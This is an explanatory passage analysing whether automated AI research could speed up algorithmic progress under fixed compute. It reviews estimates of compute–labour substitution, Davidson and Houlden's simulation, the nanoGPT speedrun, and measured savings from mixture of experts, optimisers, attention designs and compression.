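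Erdil and Barnett also point out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, and that research sped up only slightly. They describe their evidence as low-quality and do not rule out that AI research is an exception. Their observation was fair in early 2025, but AI tools have since become much more useful to researchers.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

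Davidson's reply in Forethought's note mainly questions whether estimates of ρ from factories apply to research. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and applying their estimates to an AI company would mean extrapolating over many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Longer-run studies find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

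He also objects that the formula counts compute as an input when it should count experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments without more chips.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute these experiments need, because developers use the efficiency gains to train stronger models. Davidson replies that if these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet he sees no sign that progress slowed.

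This is a serious problem for the strictest version of the sceptic's argument, but the calculation uses a world total. A leading company could have run more large experiments even while the world as a whole had enough compute for fewer. Anthropic may be an example. By Kaplan's account, most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would leave more of its compute for tests near that size.

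Eth and Davidson give a more direct reason to think small tests can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research on prompting and on the software that lets a model use tools needs few large experiments anyway.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. This is his own judgement, formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A hundredfold gain is much smaller, so his chance for that must be higher.

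### Evidence from company spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' spending to study how well compute and labour can replace each other. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages since 2014. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute must be a good replacement for labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so there is a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

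They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, running up to 2024. Measuring compute in the ordinary way, they found σ = 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion if r is high enough. Then they counted compute in experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs:

number of frontier experiments = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If results carry over from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reverses because training runs grew so much that, even though compute became cheaper, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

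The data are weak where the two results differ. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year, which assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final runs, not a third as much. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio was steady, but if it changed over time, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

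A later paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It concludes that a software-driven explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. A company could find out by checking how often its small tests predicted the results of its largest runs. It could also give some teams more researchers and others more compute, an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest but expect to be expensive.

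### How fast full automation might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on the outcome. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and people never pause the work for safety checks or legal review. The time each doubling of software takes then changes according to:

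next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The new parameter p describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%, and having 30 times as many makes it 2.8 times as fast. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by another factor of 5.5, for 15x in total. Surveys of AI researchers implied between 10x and 28x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, with a range of 2x to 32x, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

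They let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. As it gets closer to the limits, r falls to zero. Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave the following chances:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
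| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year of progress" here means a tenfold rise in effective compute, which recently came half from chips and half from software. In the simulation, chips are fixed, so all of it has to come from software. Three years of progress is then a 1,000x software gain, and two years is a 100x gain. If the model is right, a company with fully automated research would be more likely than not to reach 100x within a year.

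The inputs are largely guesses, and Davidson and Houlden say so. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". The median for r shows how much judgement went into it:

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes the AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
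| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to the initial one only because upward adjustments of nearly 3x and downward adjustments of more than 3x roughly cancel. A modest change to any of these adjustments could move r to the other side of 1. In a variant where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, apparently because that variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

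The model also uses a power function, which puts no ceiling on speed. With the manufacturing value of ρ = −0.4, progress could never exceed 5.7 times today's speed, so Davidson and Houlden's median starting speed of 8x would be impossible. Their 60% estimate applies only if Erdil and Barnett are wrong about bottlenecks.

Training time could also slow progress, since a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. A 30x gain could cut training time to a third and still leave 10x for a stronger model. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the results hardly changed.

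Until AI can do every research task, people, rather than experiments, may limit the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, but the extra ones soon have to wait for people to finish the tasks that only people can do. Greater capability lets AI do more of those tasks, but the same compute then has to cover more work. An intelligence explosion needs enough of both. The model leaves out experiments, so any limit they impose would be additional.

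Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI already raises research productivity enough for AI progress to speed itself up. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A generous reading of Anthropic's own figures gives about 9% per point from early 2025 to mid-2026. They expect this figure to rise as models improve, so it reflects conditions in 2026 and is weak evidence about full automation.

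Forecasters were cautious too. In a small survey in August 2025, METR asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple before 2029. The median answer was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten people with strong forecasting records. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the second group's median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Such projects would presumably include running experiments, so the answers suggest that neither group thought good AI researchers would be enough for a large acceleration by that date.

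### What small tests can miss

Testing is even harder when gains depend on scale. Suppose an automated researcher tests the Chinchilla correction at 10^20 FLOP, where by Gundlach and colleagues' formula it saves only about 1.2x, alongside a minor refinement that saves 1.5x at every scale. The refinement looks better in this test, although at 10^23 FLOP the correction's gain is about five times as large. Observing that directly would take a test with 1,000 times the compute.

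Researchers can partly avoid this by testing each idea at several small scales and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve this way. Slopes from small runs may not reliably predict the saving at large scale, but a company only needs them to choose which ideas to test at full size. A few hundred small runs followed by two or three big ones would use much less compute than testing every idea at full size.

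Some methods may not work at small scale. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only if it sometimes succeeds at a task, and a small model may never succeed. Forethought thinks it probably depends on scale for that reason, though nobody has measured how its savings change with compute. If it does depend on scale, an automated researcher limited to small models could have tried one of the most valuable recent methods and dropped it.

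Larger experiments also make a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. At the scale of 2026, a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM by 100x instead of the 1,000x a well-built one would achieve, but nobody could overlook it. In a small experiment, the same version might lose to a well-tuned rival. With fixed compute, researchers would lose this source of discoveries because they would never reach a new scale.

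Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that no discovery raises capability until the company trains with more compute. They don't claim that this formula is correct. In their view, developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods to suit it. Researchers stuck with fixed compute would look for other things, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

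Forethought adds that few people have had enough compute to experiment at the current frontier, so there may be more left to find there than the record from smaller scales suggests. These are reasons to doubt any forecast based on past rates, including pessimistic ones. But under these arguments, rapid progress would depend on a kind of discovery that leading companies have had little reason to pursue.

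### The time to 100x with ten times the labour

Suppose a company's algorithms were improving by 3x a year before AI gave it a labour uplift of 10x. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. With ten times the experiment compute as well, it speeds up by a factor of ten. If the new pace lasted, the time needed for a 100x gain would fall from 4.2 years to 14 months without the extra compute and 5 months with it.

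The new pace would probably not last. Research effort had to grow steadily to keep efficiency rising at 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort, counting both labour and compute, also grew about 3x a year, so doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. (This return of 1 is for labour and compute together. With compute fixed and a labour exponent of 0.55, r is 0.55.) If effort has tripled every year, all past research adds up to 1/ln 3, or 0.91, years of work at today's rate. A 100x gain needs another 99 times that amount, which would take about 90 years at today's rate or about 25 years at 3.5 times that rate.

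That is too pessimistic if the AI researchers keep improving. Suppose instead that labour grows in proportion to efficiency, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If A is efficiency relative to today and f is the initial speed-up, efficiency grows according to

dA/dt = ln 3 · f · A^0.55

and the time to reach A = 100 is (100^0.45 − 1) ÷ (0.45 · ln 3 · f) years. The table compares these cases and adds one in which the return to research is 2, equivalent to an r of 1.1, close to Davidson and Houlden's median:

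| Assumption | Same compute | 10x compute |
|---|---|---|
| The new pace lasts | 14 months | 5 months |
| Return of 1, uplift stays at 10x | 25 years | 9 years |
| Return of 1, labour grows with efficiency | 4 years | 17 months |
| Return of 2, labour grows with efficiency | 13 months | 4.5 months |

Extra compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast in every row, but the return to research matters even more. With the same compute and growing labour, raising the return from 1 to 2 cuts the time from four years to 13 months. Only two entries are under a year, and both require ten times the experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, so a company with a constant share of that stock would wait nearly two years for a tenfold increase.

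## How much single changes save, and whether the savings multiply

The calculations above assume a smooth rate of progress, but automated researchers would have to find specific changes to a model or its training. The number of changes they need for a hundredfold gain depends on how much compute each one saves and how well the savings combine. Researchers have tested many past changes one at a time, and the savings are usually smaller in careful retests than in the original papers.

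### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides the largest part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router picks eight of 256 experts, a token activates about 3% of the expert parameters. Training compute is still about 6ND, but N counts only the active parameters, so a developer can add experts with almost no extra FLOP. However, the whole model still has to fit in memory, and the chips have to pass tokens between the machines that hold the experts.

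*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gives a scaling law for how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves over a dense one. The saving is a power of the share of experts in use, with exponent a + d · log C, where C is training compute and a and d are fitted constants. The same design therefore saves more in a larger run. With about one expert in 32 active, the law predicts a saving of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP. The researchers fitted the law to designs that saved less than 6x, and it accurately predicted the results of more efficient designs.

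If the saving grows as a power of the ratio of total to active experts, a sevenfold saving with one expert in 32 active implies an exponent of about 0.56 (32^0.56 ≈ 7). If that held for even sparser models, quadrupling the number of experts while keeping the same number active would roughly double the saving, but the experts would take up four times the memory.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a saving of about 2x, based partly on an image-recognition study that found slightly less. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7x to 11x. Their lower figure comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token. Their upper figure comes from the earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many ways besides their use of experts. They also cite DeepSeekMoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that performed about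 as well as the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a saving of 2.5x.

It is unclear how long the saving keeps growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of when extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent. In those cases, the saving would be about the same at every scale. For runs up to 10^22 FLOP, a saving of 2x to 7x seems a reasonable estimate. Developers such as DeepSeek already use mixture of experts, so they can gain only from better versions of it.

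### Attention that needs less memory

Attention is the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. Several "heads" make these comparisons in parallel, and for each earlier token they use two sets of numbers, called keys and values. A model generating text keeps the keys and values in memory, in a cache that grows with every token.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) includes a model trained at Nvidia with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads, with 128 numbers per head. If each head had its own keys and values, the key-value cache would hold 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 = 262,144 numbers per token. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, the cache shrinks to 65,536 numbers. Multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set, would reduce it to 8,192. Latent attention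 stores a short compressed vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

These designs mainly make a trained model more efficient to run. In the original 2019 tests of multi-query attention, which Sanderson and colleagues review, the time to generate a token fell by a factor of about 12, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Training time per token barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, so the training multiplier is about 1.

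Sparse and linear attention reduce the amount of arithmetic. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In one design, the number of comparisons for a passage of n tokens grows as n√n instead of n². Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates at each token, so the arithmetic grows only in proportion to n. However, the model recalls earlier text less exactly.

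How much this can save depends on the length of the passages. A common estimate of the FLOP needed to process one token is

2N + 2 · l · n · d

where N is the number of parameters, l the number of layers, n the length of the passage and d the width of the network. The second term is the cost of the comparisons. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 4,096, it makes up 6% of the total for passages of 4,096 tokens and 68% for passages of 131,072. Even a method that removed all the comparisons without harming the model would therefore save at most 1.07x on the short passages and 3.1x on the long ones.

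Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless credit sparse attention with 4.8x to 7x. They get the 4.8x by multiplying a twofold cut in parameters by a 2.4-fold cut in time per training step, but a smaller model is one reason each step took less time, so this counts part of the gain twice. The 7x comes from a later design's speed-up of the attention step alone. In their own small experiments, sparse attention made training less efficient, with multipliers of 0.52 for a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.96 for one of about 110 million. (The second figure is odd, because the larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542. By the study's own definition, its multiplier should be above 1.)

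### Small refinements and weak baselines

Gundlach and colleagues measured several common refinements on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time:

| Refinement | Saving |
|---|---|
| Normalising the network's internal numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal coding of word order | 1.44x |
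| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.09x |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

Published claims are often larger, but retests have been reducing them for years. In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues found that a well-tuned standard LSTM beat several newer designs that had reportedly outperformed it. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the Transformer in one shared setting and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor changes or came from the team's own codebase. The original experimenters had often put more effort into tuning the new method than the old one, or had found something that worked only in their own set-up.

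### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of each parameter's step separately. Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. The model then needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the method with latent attention and mixture of experts, reports that the Muon optimiser needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, a saving of about 2x.

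Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims against a better baseline. They compared 11 optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one's settings one at a time until no change helped. Many earlier papers had used AdamW with a poor learning rate. Correcting it alone made training a small model up to 2x more efficient, as large a gain as most of the new optimisers were said to give. Compared with the tuned AdamW, no optimiser improved efficiency by more than about 1.4x, and the best improved it by only 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. From fitted curves, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

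Full tuning took too much compute for the largest models, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller ones. They checked the result with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains seem to fade because of poor extrapolation. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules suited to each optimiser, Muon saved about 1.4x at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, its advantage soon disappeared.

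Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05). A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore account for the whole apparent benefit of a new optimiser, or hide a real one.

Three papers from 2026 suggest that Muon's advantage can survive at larger scales. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues held the overall size of each parameter matrix constant during training, and the saving at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 1.1x to between 1.2x and 1.3x. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* reports savings of 1.55x for Muon and 2.01x for a new variant. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports a 1.58x saving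 over ordinary Muon for another variant at 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A closely related version without that variant's rule for scaling the learning rate did worse than ordinary Muon, with a multiplier of 0.70.

The largest of these tests also counts against the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and both Muon and a related optimiser called SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse at that size. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, but they do not by themselves reduce the FLOP required.

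Based on these tests, replacing a well-tuned AdamW with Muon most likely saves 1.1x to 1.5x. The newest variants may reach 2x, but their results come from the teams that designed them.

### Saving operations and saving time

FlashAttention saves time without reducing FLOP. It cuts traffic to and from a GPU's main memory, which is much slower than the chip's arithmetic. Standard attention writes a large table of comparisons to that memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast local memory, so it never stores the whole table.

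This makes the attention step 2 to 4 times as fast, but attention is only part of a training run. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, FlashAttention cut the total time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, speedups of 1.3x and 1.5x. A company with a fixed number of chips benefits from such a saving just as it would from a saving in FLOP, up to the limit on chip use described earlier.

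Muon can also make training slower. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters on a single GPU. With the same amount of text, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in every run. But its updates took up more than half of the training time, against about 9% for AdamW, and the smaller model processed text at 38% of its speed with AdamW. To match AdamW on time, Muon would have had to reach the same loss with 2.7 times fewer tokens. Averaged over training, AdamW had the lower loss for the time spent.

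Akhtar and colleagues warn that this ranking may not hold for larger models or better software. Wen and colleagues (2025) estimate that such optimisers add less than 10% overhead when implemented well. Even so, 6ND leaves out the optimiser's own arithmetic, so a saving in tokens is not always an equal saving in compute.

### When savings multiply

Suppose change A saves a factor m_A on its own and change B saves m_B. Together they save

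m_AB = m_A · m_(B given A)

where the last term is B's saving once A is in place. The separate savings multiply only if B saves as much with A as without it. For a whole list of changes, each one's saving has to be unaffected by all the others.

Two changes that remove the same waste fail this condition. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 60 of them on text that teaches the model nothing. A filter that removes 50 of the wasted units halves the compute, a saving of 2x. A training method that skips 50 of them also saves 2x on its own. Together they can remove at most the 60 wasted units, which leaves 40 and saves 2.5x instead of 4x. If both remove the same 50 units, they save only 2x. To reach 4x, one change could halve the number of tokens while the other halved the compute used on each token.

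Two changes together can also save more than the product of their separate savings. Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute, and two changes each remove 30 units from separate parts of it. Each saves 1.43x alone, and the product is 2.04x, but together they leave 40 units, a saving of 2.5x.

Two groups have compared the product of separate savings with the measured total:

| Changes | Experiment | Product | Measured |
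|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, rotary coding and FlashAttention | Sanderson and colleagues, about 50 million parameters | 3.65x | 3.48x |
| The same three | Sanderson and colleagues, about 110 million parameters | 1.92x | 1.80x |
| Four refinements to the Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.55x | 1.33x |
| The same four and the switch from LSTM to Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 21.7x | 7.9x |

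Sanderson and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, for 50,000 steps, far fewer than the 600,000 or so that the full-size model needs to converge. They added each change to a bare baseline, and the combined saving was close to the product of the separate savings. The combined gain fell from 3.5x to 1.8x in the larger model because the separate gains shrank, not because they overlapped more. Part of the gain also came from adding layer normalisation to the baseline. Language models have used layer normalisation for years, so a developer today could not get that part of the gain again.

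Gundlach and colleagues instead removed one component at a time from a modern model. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. The test then exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. Some of the apparent overlap may therefore come from the way they measured the separate savings.

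Their figure of 1.33x, which comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, is also uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead, the four refinements together saved 2.7x, much closer to the 3.55x that full multiplication would give. There is good evidence for some overlap, but the estimate of how much depends heavily on the method.

Whether two changes combine well can also depend on the model. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two adjustments to Muon on a standard Transformer with 350 million parameters. One lowered perplexity from 16.60 to 16.52, the other lowered it to 16.57, and both together lowered it to 16.51. The combined improvement of 0.09 is most of the 0.11 that the two would give if they added up fully. On Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, each adjustment helped on its own, but the improvements did not add up. An automated researcher would therefore have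 to test combinations as well as single changes, and 20 changes form 190 pairs.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives the most detailed record of how savings build up. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they can change almost anything except the text. Each record builds on the previous one, so its gain is what the new changes save with the earlier ones already in place. The gains therefore multiply to the total by definition.

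Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from early 2025, lists the starting time of 45 minutes and the 20 records that followed in the next eight months. Together they cut the time to 2.93 minutes, or by 15x. The gains were very uneven:

| Change | Minutes before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New activation function, extra normalisation and two other changes | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x |
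| Better learning rate and rotary coding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x |
| FlexAttention, with much longer passages | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x |
| Extra connections between layers and two other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32x |
| Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26x |
| The other 15 records | | median 1.08x, 3.1x together |

Even the largest gain was below 1.5x and came from several changes at once. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, progress then stalled near three minutes until July 2025, after which contestants cut the time to two minutes and 20 seconds. By June 2026, the record was 79.7 seconds, 34 times faster than the first time. Wang (2026) reports that AI-driven work at the company Recursive then lowered it to 77.34 seconds.

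Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments at MIT, analysed the contest by type of change in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He had the AI model Claude assign each record to one main category, such as architecture, optimiser or systems, and checked a sample himself. Changes to the architecture contributed most. He also used AI tools to estimate the FLOP in each run and found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as faster software, contributed a speedup of only about 1.1x.

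The project's own figures support this. By early 2025, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold cut that accounts for most of the 15-fold fall in time. That leaves about 1.1x for systems changes, but three of them together saved 1.33x: spreading Muon's extra work across the chips (1.16x), upgrading the software library (1.09x) and using a lower-precision number format (1.05x). Much of this probably offset slowdowns that other changes had caused. Spreading out Muon's work, for example, reduced overhead that Muon itself had introduced.

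The contest's pace of nearly 6x a year overstates how fast people were inventing new methods. The contest began from a copy of a 2019 model, and early entrants could adopt techniques already published by others, such as rotary position embeddings. Gundlach spreads the gains over the seven years since 2019 and gets about 1.6x a year with the training text held constant.

Not all of the gains carry over to larger models. When the project's founder, Keller Jordan, applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on one test for $233 instead of $576, about 2.5x cheaper. The same methods had made the small model about 3.5x faster to train. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page, some tricks are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andrej Karpathy credits the speedrun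 with many of the latest improvements to nanochat, a separate project.

### How often one change reaches 10x

Most of the changes measured here save between 1.05x and 2x, and the median speedrun record saved 1.09x. Only three changes in about a decade plausibly pass 10x, and none of them would have shown a tenfold saving in a small experiment, because their savings depend on scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers passes 10x in all but the smallest runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla correction saves more than 10x over Kaplan's rule in runs above roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Mixture of experts may pass 10x in very large runs if its advantage keeps growing.

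Without another change of that size, a hundredfold saving requires many small ones. If the small savings multiply fully, reaching a hundredfold takes about 14 changes of 1.4x or 53 of 1.09x. If overlap removes a quarter of each gain on a logarithmic scale, the numbers rise to 18 and 71. The speedrun started with a model well behind the best known methods, and after two years of public effort its 34x gain is still a factor of three short of a hundredfold.

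## What compression saves and where it stops

Compression makes a trained model smaller, sometimes by a larger factor than the speedrun's 34x. In 2015, three researchers cut the storage an image classifier needed 35-fold with no loss of accuracy. Compression can also reduce the resources needed to run a model, but it rarely cuts the compute needed to train one, and the biggest savings often depend on a larger model that somebody has already trained.

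### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores each of a model's numbers with fewer bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's 4-bit format, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit parameters to these values, the format groups them into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor that maps its largest number to 6. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02. A parameter of 0.046 then becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the chip reads it back as 0.04. The scale factor takes 8 bits, so each parameter uses 4.5 bits on average, and the model takes up about 3.6 times less space than with 16-bit numbers.

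A chip that generates text for a few users spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so a quantized model also runs faster. In training, most of the time is spent on large matrix multiplications. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that rounding only the parameters saves no training compute. The chip can multiply faster only if all the numbers in the multiplication are in the shorter format.

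Pruning removes the connections whose parameters are closest to zero and then retrains the rest to make up for their removal. It saves storage, although the file has to record where the remaining connections are. It saves running time only if the hardware can skip the removed connections. Since the developer has to train the full network first, pruning adds to training compute.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained to predict only the token that came next in the text. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters takes up a tenth of the space and needs about a tenth of the compute per token. Whether distillation saves training compute depends on how one counts the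 compute used for the teacher.

### How AlexNet shrank 35-fold

Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, combined pruning and quantization with Huffman coding, which gives the shortest codes to the most common values. They applied the three steps in turn to AlexNet:

| Step | Size afterwards | Gain from this step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 MB | | |
| Pruning | 27 MB | 9x | 9x |
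| Quantization | 8.9 MB | 3x | 27x |
| Huffman coding | 6.9 MB | 1.3x | 35x |

The error rate was 42.78% both before and after compression. Pruning kept 11% of the connections. For quantization, Han and colleagues grouped similar parameters and gave each group one shared value, so the file stored a 5- or 8-bit code for each connection instead of a 32-bit number. This step shrank the file only 3x because the file also had to store each connection's position, which took about 4 bits.

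Pruning reduces the number of parameters and quantization reduces the bits used to store each one, so their savings multiply. Pruning also made quantization easier, because the same set of shared values had to represent 6.7 million parameters instead of about 60 million. Either method alone began to reduce accuracy once the network shrank below about 8% of its original size, but together they shrank it to 3% without losing accuracy.

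Compressing AlexNet added to the compute used for training, because Han and colleagues started from a fully trained network and retrained it after pruning and again after quantization. The speedup was also much smaller than 35x. They timed only the pruned layers, because existing software could not run the quantized ones. With one image at a time, the pruned layers ran 3 to 4 times as fast as the originals. But with batches of 64 images, every pruned layer they tested on a desktop GPU was slower, in one case by nearly a factor of six. Training uses large batches, so this kind of pruning would probably slow it down.

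Compression also has less to remove from a modern language model. AlexNet started with 32-bit numbers, while developers now usually start with 16 bits or fewer, which at least halves the possible gain from quantization. AlexNet also had about 96% of its parameters in three layers that could lose most of their connections, while most of its other layers had to keep more than a third of theirs.

### Fewer bits, more damage

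Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1 would shrink a model 16x, and a company that already runs its models at 4 bits has at most 4x left. The practical limit comes sooner. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters:

effective parameters = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits and γ a fitted constant. At high precision the bracket is close to 1, so removing a few bits has little effect, but at low precision the bracket falls steeply. They estimated that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss, which would cancel most or all of the saving. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a paper on models with very few bits per parameter, uses a similar formula, in which each extra bit adds less than the one before.

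Kumar and colleagues also found that quantization does more damage to models trained on more text per parameter. They argue that such a model stores more information in each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Past a certain point, extra training would make the quantized model worse. This would be a serious limit, because developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient for training, so that the models need less compute to run.

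Later work suggests that the amount of training text is not the main cause of the damage from quantization. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For one model, SmolLM3, the damage stayed nearly constant for about 10 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end. They also trained models with 160 million parameters on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and quantization did about the same damage to all of them. Averaging several versions of a model reduced the damage.

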